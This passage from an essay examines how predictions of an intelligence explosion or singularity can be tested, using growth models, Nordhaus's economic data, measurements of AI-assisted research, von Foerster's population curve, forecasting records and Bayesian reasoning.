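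The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and proposed a formula. In his model, the effort going into improving an AI rises in proportion to its intelligence I, and the difficulty of further improvement falls as 1/I. Intelligence therefore grows at a rate proportional to I² and reaches infinity in a finite time (eighteen months, in his example). To support the falling difficulty, Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But effort had risen steeply, and when Thorstad corrects for this, the history of hardware suggests that improvement has become more difficult. Bostrom's singularity claim could thus be tested against existing data, and it fit them poorly.

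### How a small difference becomes a large one

Much of this disagreement comes down to one number. Take the growth equation from the discussion of accelerating returns, set the constant k to 1, and write the exponent as 1 + e:

dA/dt = A^(1+e), with A(0) = 1

Here A is the capability of AI and t is time in arbitrary units. The solution is A = (1 − et)^(−1/e), or A = exp(t) when e is zero. If e is positive, A becomes infinite at t = 1/e. If e is negative, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.

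| e | A at t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 12.9 | 3,125 |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 55 |
| −0.2 | 1.61 | 2.49 | 5.4 | 19 |

At t = 1, the explosive path is only 12% above the exponential one, and the slowing path is 8% below it. Nobody measures AI capability accurately enough to be confident about gaps of that size. By t = 4, the explosive path is 57 times as high as the exponential one, and at t = 5 it reaches infinity. People who wait for the curves to separate clearly will therefore learn late which path AI is following.

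Even a well-measured exponent may change. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an explosive growth curve to world population, and it reached infinity in 2026. The curve described the past quite well. But people then began to have fewer children, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Looking for a singularity in the economy

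In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs in national statistics that information technology is about to make the economy grow much faster. He counts growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity.

His main model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which includes computers and software. Information capital keeps getting better and cheaper. Growth then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace workers with capital as capital gets cheaper. If it is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck and growth slows. If it is above 1, capital takes over more and more of production, and growth accelerates without limit because people can produce more capital but not more labour. With an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that improves by 10% a year, growth in his simulation rises past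 the top of the chart after about seventy years.

An economy heading toward a singularity should show certain signs long before it gets there. Nordhaus proposed six, and a seventh based on what consumers buy. He checked them against US data in the version of his paper he circulated in 2015.

| Expected symptom | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast-growing productivity | In twelve well-measured industries, shifts in spending took about 0.1 percentage points a year off consumption growth | Failed |
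| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and did not accelerate | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods become cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Their relative price fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Failed |
| Capital rises rapidly relative to output | It fell slightly in all three periods | Failed |
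| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passed |
| Wages grow faster | Real wages grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Failed |

The two successes give little support to people who expect a singularity. In the simulation, growth becomes very rapid when capital receives about 80% of income. At the post-2000 pace, the American economy would reach that share in about 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus also warns that capital's share may have risen for unrelated reasons, such as the way statisticians treat housing.

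He anticipated the complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of free online services. He estimated these services were worth about 0.7% of national income by 2015. If statisticians had missed all of this, they would have underestimated productivity growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year. He added that errors in measuring prices would hardly affect the tests of capital's share and of information capital, because both use the amounts people actually spent or received.

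*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, reports that four of the main model's six predictions failed when tested against the data. The results count against the idea that ordinary computers were gradually moving the American economy towards explosive growth. They provide little evidence about an explosion that begins when AI takes over AI research, since that could start inside a few companies and leave national statistics unchanged until late in the process. The data also end years before companies began to use large language models. The tests have the considerable merit that anyone can repeat them with new figures, but they may not give an early sign of such an explosion.

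### Measuring the feedback itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" in AI research, in which progress speeds up even if the number of researchers, the supply of computers and all other outside inputs stay the same. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some writers mean any use of AI to improve AI, while others mean a process that runs without people. A prediction that uses the term without saying which meaning is intended can hardly fail a test.

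Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Two feedbacks affect how quickly it grows. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also produce more capable AIs, which can help to find more algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

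(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

If the elasticities are constant, the left-hand side is the exponent 1 + e in the growth model. The first term covers Thorstad's fishing pond, in which ideas become harder to find, and it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The second term covers Good's contribution, the help that AIs give in designing better AIs. An explosion is therefore still possible when ideas become harder to find, as long as the AIs help enough to make up the difference. But the sum might still be less than 1, so Good was too quick to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines.

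Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three terms whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return on research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and research effort has roughly tripled too. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale, and find that doubling a model's effective computing power adds about 4.5 points. This makes another term 6.5. The remaining term, how much each additional point increases research effort, must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

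The only evidence they have for that last term is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required the staff to become about nine times as productive.

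So the feedback seems too weak to sustain itself, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. It is self-reported, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the estimated gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

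The other inputs are no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If the true figure were ten and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the fourfold gain would be more than enough to reach it. In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the benefit of each additional point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

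### What the companies report

Most of the other measurements come from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of several of Cunningham and colleagues' figures, reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Both figures show that AI has become more useful. But a program can have more lines without being better, and neither figure measures how much faster the next model arrived.

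*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that AI can do a growing share of research without any sustained process of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Each system has to help build a successor that is better at making improvements, either because it needs less effort for a similar gain or because it achieves more with the same resources. This has to continue from one system to the next, so a single impressive model could not pass the test. The test fits Good's idea better than a count of tasks does.

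Anthropic has also set a threshold: a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. This is easier to understand than an elasticity, but it tests something different. A company might double its pace without any feedback by buying many more computers. Self-sustaining feedback might begin slowly and take a while to double the pace.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. If this 26% had once taken up 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, they could get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before, which is well short of double. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller because people spend time supervising. A company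 that wanted to know whether its progress had doubled would therefore have to measure progress directly.

Cunningham and colleagues list figures they would like companies to publish, including how much they spend on running AI for research. They also suggest experiments that randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would again be self-reported, but they would at least address the right question.

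### Grading a scenario in advance

Another way to make a singularity prediction testable is to state what should happen beforehand and when. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027 and building superintelligence by the end of that year. It also gives dates for many earlier developments, such as scores on particular AI tests.

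Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the quantities they could measure had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. They were grading their own predictions, but they had published them beforehand, so anyone else can grade them too.

Superintelligence would slip from late 2027 to about the spring of 2029 if the whole schedule stretched evenly, but there is no good reason to expect that. In the growth model, the exponential path reaches 3.05 only 12% later than the explosive path with e = 0.2, but takes twice as long to reach 3,125. A slightly slow start might therefore mean a short delay, or that the feedback is weaker than the scenario assumed and the explosion will never come.

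According to a September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that happens, a weak form of the condition in Good's argument will have been met, and people can check whether progress then accelerates. If AI does not reach that point by then, the extrapolations will have failed, but Good's conditional claim will remain untested.

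### Tests of stand-ins

Each of these tests measures a stand-in for part of the process, such as wages or the productivity of engineers, rather than a singularity itself. The link between the stand-in and the singularity is a further assumption, and defenders can always blame a failed test on it, as Duhem and Quine would have expected. They can reply to Nordhaus's results that the statistics are wrong, or that an explosion would start in AI companies and reach the wider economy later.

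Researchers can test these replies too. Nordhaus examined the first and found that the missing output was far too small to rescue the prediction. The second is more plausible, and researchers can test it by looking inside the companies, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Someone who makes that reply should accept that weak feedback inside the companies counts against an explosion starting soon. If they make a new excuse for that result too, the problem is their reasoning rather than the tests.

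A successful test has the opposite weakness, because the trend may not last. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper but leaves the other unchanged. Progress might look self-sustaining for a time, but the total cost would never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely. They also think AI progress might accelerate in narrow skills with answers that are easy to check, such as programming, but not in the broader abilities that would transform the economy. Chalmers had similarly distinguished the ability that improves itself from the abilities people care about, and he thought the connection between them needed its own evidence.

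Thorstad's complaint about Turing also applies here, because each measurement covers only one place on the curve. If researchers found next year that each additional point raised research productivity by 20%, they would have good evidence that progress was accelerating, but much weaker evidence that the acceleration would continue until machines were a hundred times as capable.

An imperfect stand-in can still change a forecast. Suppose someone gives a singularity by 2045 a 30% chance. She thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing self-sustaining feedback by 2030 if the singularity is coming by 2045, and a 40% chance if it is not. Her estimate should rise to about 46% (0.24/0.52) if she sees the feedback by 2030, and fall to 12.5% (0.06/0.48) if she does not.

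The 80% and the 40% are judgements, and someone who adjusted them after seeing the result could reach any conclusion she liked. Believers and sceptics would learn more if they wrote down their expectations first. A believer might expect the gain from each point of capability to pass 15% by 2028, and a sceptic might expect it to stay below 10%. They could agree now on who would measure the gain and how, and by the end of 2028 at least one of them would have been wrong.

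## What failed predictions and counterexamples show

A failed prediction can refute a date or a supposed law, and it can give people good reason to stop trusting the method behind it. Some sceptics go further and treat the many failed predictions about technology as grounds for rejecting the whole idea of a singularity. Believers reply, correctly, that past mistakes can't settle what will happen in 2045.

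One kind of thing people call a counterexample is a prediction whose date has passed. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. No computer could reliably do this in 2000. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with another person and with GPT-4.5, a language model that was playing a persona. They took the model for the human 73% of the time. Turing's date was wrong, but that was no reason to think the event would never happen.

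Another example is a technology that people expected but never got. AT&T began selling a videophone service in Pittsburgh in 1970, and hardly anybody wanted it. For the next thirty years, a sceptic could have cited the videophone as a standard example of a failed prediction, but then video calls became common. The failure in the 1970s showed that people don't adopt everything engineers can build, but it didn't show whether they would adopt a cheaper version later.

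A growth trend can also level off. Airliners became much faster between the 1930s and the 1960s, but their cruising speed has hardly changed since. This refutes any law under which every technology keeps improving exponentially, although computer chips did continue to improve.

### The population curve that ended in 2026

Heinz von Foerster's explosive curve for world population levelled off in reality, and it also had a date. He published it in the journal *Science* in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its difficulties and grow faster still. They fitted a curve based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time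 of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the formula divides by zero and the population becomes infinite.

Von Foerster's curve grows faster than an exponential, although some recent coverage, including UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), describes it as exponential growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but each doubling on von Foerster's curve takes about half the time left until doomsday, so the next three after 1960 would have taken roughly 33, 17 and 8 years.

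The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards and found that the first human being must have lived about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. The formula could therefore hold only for a limited range of dates, and they had no independent reason to think that 2026 was inside that range.

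| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The curve predicted world population well for three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it came closer in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. In 1987 the management scholar Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited by UA.News, thinks it began to fall behind in about 1993. The one-year difference between these accounts is well within the uncertainty of population estimates.

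Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen the failure sooner. The curve requires growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.4% in 1985 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and was about 1.8% in 1985. So when Umpleby called the population "still ahead of schedule", it was already growing more slowly than the curve required, and was ahead only because it had grown faster than the curve earlier.

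We can already test the prediction, even though the doomsday date's margin of error of five and a half years extends to 2032. If doomsday moves to the middle of 2032 and the rest of the formula stays the same, the curve still gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020, almost twice the real number.

Origo's Hungarian news report *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), published two weeks before the predicted date, explains what went wrong. The population had grown faster because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents were having more. As fewer children died, and as contraception and city life spread, parents chose smaller families. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

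Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and some readers thought the whole article was tongue-in-cheek. If they meant only this conditional claim, it has not been refuted, because the population did not keep growing that way. But they also said that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, which was a forecast and turned out badly. They were largely right that food production would keep up, at a time when many scientists expected mass famine.

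The failure refutes that extrapolation, along with any general rule that growth which has accelerated for two thousand years will keep accelerating. It doesn't refute Good's intelligence explosion, since population growth slowed because parents wanted fewer children, and a company that can copy a program faces other limits, such as chips, electricity and money. Still, nobody could have learned from the curve itself what would stop it. Anyone who extends a curve of AI progress should at least be able to say what could slow that progress, as falling birth rates slowed population growth.

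### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

AI researchers have a reputation for always saying that human-level AI is twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether this is true in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

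The reputation was partly deserved. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The researchers found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

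Armstrong and Sotala based their best-known conclusion on a mistake. They had concluded that experts predicted no better than anybody else, or at least that the two groups' dates could not be told apart. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. The column they had used apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

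Armstrong then compared predictions by occupation. Among people working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. The habit of predicting about twenty years ahead was therefore most common in the first two groups.

The enthusiasts are also the most likely to publish a date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned, 65-prediction version of Armstrong and Sotala's database, suggests that people who make public statements expect AI roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. In a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973, most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but few people remember their forecast, and Armstrong and Sotala's database counted the whole survey as one prediction.

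All fifteen predictions failed because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Since they share this one cause, they count as one piece of evidence that AI is not coming, rather than fifteen. They are better evidence about the predictors. If people give about the same waiting time in 1970 and 2010, the forty years of research in between probably had little effect on their answers.

### Why Kurzweil scores 86% or 7%

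Kurzweil has made enough predictions with specific dates that people can score his accuracy, but their scores differ widely. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in the late 1990s. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total. He repeated the figure to Fortune (2017), though he admitted he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions and got an accuracy of 7%.

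Luu and Kurzweil graded different lists. Luu used one from Wikipedia because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had linked to it when he repeated the 86% claim. Luu's figure is therefore a fair reply to Diamandis, but it cannot show that Kurzweil misgraded the 147 predictions on his own list.

The 43% figure from Armstrong and colleagues' volunteers is a better check because it covers predictions for 2009 from the same period. Those volunteers were also lenient about lateness, so that leniency cannot explain the difference. A second group of volunteers, working under looser conditions, judged 57% of the predictions false or weakly false.

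Most of the gap probably comes from how people read vague sentences. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would be "largely invisible" and embedded everywhere. People might call this true because bank cards and door locks contain chips, or false because laptops still sit on desks. A reader in the forum discussion *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that only charitable graders give vague predictions the benefit of the doubt. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls grading the predictions "difficult and contentious".

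His predictions for 2019 did worse on almost any reading. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of them, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. The volunteers were unanimous about only five predictions, all of which they judged false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality, such as telephone calls with three-dimensional images.

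A percentage also doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. The volunteers thought his most accurate prediction for 2019 was that society would still have an underclass. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mainly because Caplan makes cautious predictions and bets against people who make rash ones. This is a sensible way to win bets, but it would not have led anyone to expect the smartphone.

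Some of Kurzweil's predictions came true late. Another reader in *Assessing Kurzweil* thinks that his predictions about software, such as live captions and translation apps, mostly came true after a delay, while he overestimated the changes in hardware and biology. Others have suggested that he is ten years early. If so, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true by 2039, since he made them in 1999. For the singularity, a ten-year delay would mean 2055, and a doubling, counted from his 2005 book, would mean 2085. Anyone who wants to defend the singularity prediction by adjusting its date for Kurzweil's optimism has to choose between these corrections, and can use the outcomes of his 2019 predictions to do so.

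### Predictions that something would never happen

Sceptics' predictions have failed too. The clearest refutations are of claims that something will never happen, because one counterexample is enough to disprove them. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which carried ten people.

Dreyfus correctly forecast that the early optimism about AI would fade, but he also suggested in 1965 that digital computers might be close to the limit of their abilities, and that nothing could be done at that time directly towards building intelligent ones. By 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could point to computers that beat every human at chess, translated most passages understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed such things were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues hold him to what he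 wrote in 1965. That seems fair, and people should hold Kurzweil to what he wrote too.

These failures show that being unable to see how a machine could do a task is a poor reason to conclude, as people often do, that no machine ever will. They do little to support the prediction of a singularity. Computers have played chess better than any human for more than twenty years, and this has mainly affected chess. Failed predictions are also more likely to be retold than correct ones. People tell stories about the engineer and his ten-seat plane because he was wrong, but not about the many people who correctly said that perpetual motion machines would never work.

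### Three failures in a row

Failed predictions can discredit a forecasting method without showing that the event it forecasts will never happen. Suppose a method is equally likely to be good or worthless, and each of its predictions has an 80% chance of coming true if it is good and a 20% chance if it is worthless. If three independent predictions fail, the probability that the method is good falls from 50% to about 1.5%.

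A good method fails three times running with a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, and a worthless one with a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512. The chance that the method is good is now

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.512) = 1.5%

and the chance that its next prediction comes true is 0.015 × 0.8 + 0.985 × 0.2, or about 21%.

| Failures so far | Chance that the method is good | Chance that its next prediction comes true |
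|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 21% |

Trust in the method collapses, but the chance of the next event never drops below 20%, however many predictions fail. Even a worthless method sometimes predicts events that happen for other reasons. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers were right to stop believing the boy but wrong to conclude that there was no wolf.

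This should give believers little comfort. The 20% is an assumption about how often such events happen anyway, and a believer needs a reason for it that is independent of the discredited method. If a worthless method's predictions came true only 1% of the time, the next prediction would have less than a 2% chance of coming true after the same three failures.

The calculation also treats the three failures as independent. If all three predictions had depended on one kind of chip getting faster, and its speed had stopped improving, the chance that the method is good would be closer to 20% than 1.5%. Believers can reasonably use this to defend a forecaster with a bad record, as long as they can name the shared assumption and the forecaster has since given it up.

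### Moving the date

Forecasters who miss a date usually offer another. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so they would gain years faster than they aged. By 2016, according to Luu, he had postponed this by eighteen years, to 2029. Luu also found that Kurzweil's 2001 figure for the current rise in life expectancy, almost half a year every year, was too high. The actual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

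A forecaster can keep pushing a date back in good faith. Suppose she gives an event a 5% chance of happening each year and learns nothing new. As long as it hasn't happened, she should expect to wait about thirteen and a half years for an even chance of seeing it, so her date moves back a year every year without her changing her mind. Kurzweil can't use this defence, because he says he reads his dates off a curve. The year he reads off a curve shouldn't depend on when he reads it, so if he has to move the date, something was wrong with the curve and he should explain the error.

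Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who graded their own predictions in *AI 2027*, have done better. During 2025 Kokotajlo moved his own estimate later, to about 2030, and in April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. Movement in both directions is a good sign, because a forecaster who already knows that next year she will lower her probability of a singularity by 2045, whatever happens in the meantime, should lower it now. But dates that shift by years within a few months are fragile, and nobody should plan around any one of them.

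Large groups of forecasters have revised their predictions even more. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the average predicted wait for general AI fell from about fifty years in 2020 to about five in early 2025. The site keeps its old forecasts, so anyone can see the change. The earlier forecast implies a date of about 2070 and the later one about 2030, so at least one of them will be badly wrong.

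Surveys of researchers have shifted in the same direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, whose combined answers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The likely cause is that language models improved faster than most researchers had expected. In 2022 they thought AI would not be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Evasion is an unlikely explanation, since the forecasts came from two large samples of researchers rather than one person defending a reputation.

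The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the year's news did. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every human *occupation*, the date for an even chance was 2116 instead of 2047. The two questions sound nearly the same, so a forecaster who switches between them can move her date by 69 years without changing her beliefs. This is harder to notice than an openly revised date. A forecaster can also keep a date such as 2045 and quietly lower the standard for what counts as a singularity.

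Adjusting von Foerster's curve is an easy way to evade the evidence against it. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the curve, suggests moving doomsday to about 2100 and changing the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17, which also gives a "reasonably nice fit". But the new curve requires the population to be growing by about 1.6% a year in 2026 and faster every year after that, while the real rate is below 1% and falling. The change corrects the total but repeats the original mistake about birth rates. The United Nations has also lowered its population projection since 2019, but largely because women in several big countries were having fewer children than its demographers had expected.

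## What it shows that no singularity has happened yet

Apart from the dates that have passed, sceptics can point out that nobody has ever observed a singularity. Believers answer that everything new has to happen for the first time, which is true but could be used to defend a prediction of anything at all. The absence of a singularity is evidence against a prediction only to the extent that the prediction made one likely by now.

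Whether a singularity will come in 2045 or never, we should expect none by 2026, so its absence so far gives no reason to prefer either prediction. The absence does count against a forecast made in 2000 of a 50% chance of a singularity by 2026. If the only alternative is a forecast that there would certainly be none, the odds in favour of the 50% forecast have halved.

### A letter in a desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explores a less obvious consequence of the rule, using the example of a lost letter. An assistant puts 80% of letters in a desk with eight drawers and the other 20% somewhere else, so each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter. With each empty drawer, the owner should become less confident that the letter is in the desk but more hopeful about the next drawer.

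| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

We can imagine ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked. After she finds four empty, six remain, and she can open four of those. The chance that the letter is in one of those four is 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer she opens is 1/6.

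Of the 61 students whom Falk and colleagues tested, 35 realised that the first chance falls and 27 realised that the second rises, but only 12 got both right. Many treated the 80% as a fixed property of the desk. One compared the search to a lottery, in which earlier losses don't change the odds.

A forecaster might give a singularity a 10% chance of arriving in each decade from 2000 to 2060, or 60% in all, and leave 40% for later or never. If none has come by 2030, the first three decades are ruled out and 70% of the original probability remains. The chance of a singularity by 2060 then falls from 60% to 43% (30/70), while the chance of one in the next decade rises from 10% to 14% (10/70). The forecaster would be reasoning correctly if she announced both changes, though she might seem to be making excuses.

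However, the rise depends on keeping to the original schedule. Suppose somebody took Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, spread a 90% chance evenly over those 26 years, about 3.5% per year, and left 10% for later. By the start of 2026, after 21 years without a singularity, she would have had to give that year alone about 13%. If that seemed absurd to her, she would have had good reason to doubt the schedule.

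Falk and colleagues also consider a forgetful searcher, who may open the same drawer twice. After seven fruitless looks, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next look has fallen from 10% to about 8%. AI research resembles both searches, because researchers eliminate approaches but also return to old ones. Many lost interest in neural networks around 1970, but today's language models are neural networks. An approach may have failed the first time because computers were too slow, just as a hurried searcher can miss a letter that is in the drawer.

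The continued search for superintelligence may not be a sign that it will succeed, because it can be rational to persist in a search that will fail. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses among several projects, of which at most one can succeed. In the model, if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though there is some chance that it never will.

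### Counting the years without one

Nobody has a complete list of the approaches that might lead to a singularity, so some forecasters treat each year as a new trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon did this for AI in 2012. They imagined tossing a weighted coin once a year, with heads meaning that AI arrives. By then the coin had come up tails 56 times since the Dartmouth project of 1956, the usual starting point of AI research. That many tails in a row would have only a 0.3% chance of happening if the chance of heads were 10% a year, but would be unsurprising if it were 1%.

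By 2026 the run of years without AI had reached seventy. A coin tossed once a year with a 1% chance of heads produces seventy tails in a row about half the time, and a coin with a 0.1% chance does so 93% of the time. The record therefore favours the second coin by less than two to one, even though the average wait for heads is a century with the first coin and a thousand years with the second. Seventy years without AI are strong evidence against the view that it was always just about to arrive, but only weak evidence against the view that it would take a century.

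The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a formula for such cases, the rule of succession, which he applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that, before any trials, every value of the unknown chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n years in a row without the event is then 1/(n + 1). Dividing the probability of n + m such years by the probability of n gives the chance that the next m years will also pass without it, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that it happens at least once in those years is therefore

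m / (n + m + 1)

Seventy years passed between 1956 and 2026, so the chance of a first singularity in the next twenty is 20/91, or 22%. Counting from 1760, around the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, gives 7%. Counting from 2000 gives 43%, and counting from the first modern humans, about 300,000 years ago, gives less than 0.01%.

No singularity happened before or after any of these dates, so people cannot use the record to tell which start is right and have to choose on other grounds. The best argument for 1956 is that hardly anyone was trying to build intelligent machines before then, and people learn little about how hard a task is from centuries when nobody attempted it. But the same argument could support a later date, since the computers of 1956 were far too weak for most of what researchers now do with computers.

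### Davidson's version

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed this approach much further. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036, defining AGI strictly as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI in this sense is not itself a singularity, so anyone who uses his figures to forecast one must also consider what AGI would lead to.

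Using Laplace's rule, Davidson calculated a 20% chance of success by 2036. He rejected this figure because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. Big research projects rarely go so well. If each trial lasted a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years would have been 99%, and such a trivial choice shouldn't change the result.

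His solution was to choose a realistic chance for the first year. If it is 1/N, then in his preferred version the chance for the next year, after n years of failure, is 1/(N + n). The chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. For the twenty years from 2026, the formula gives these results:

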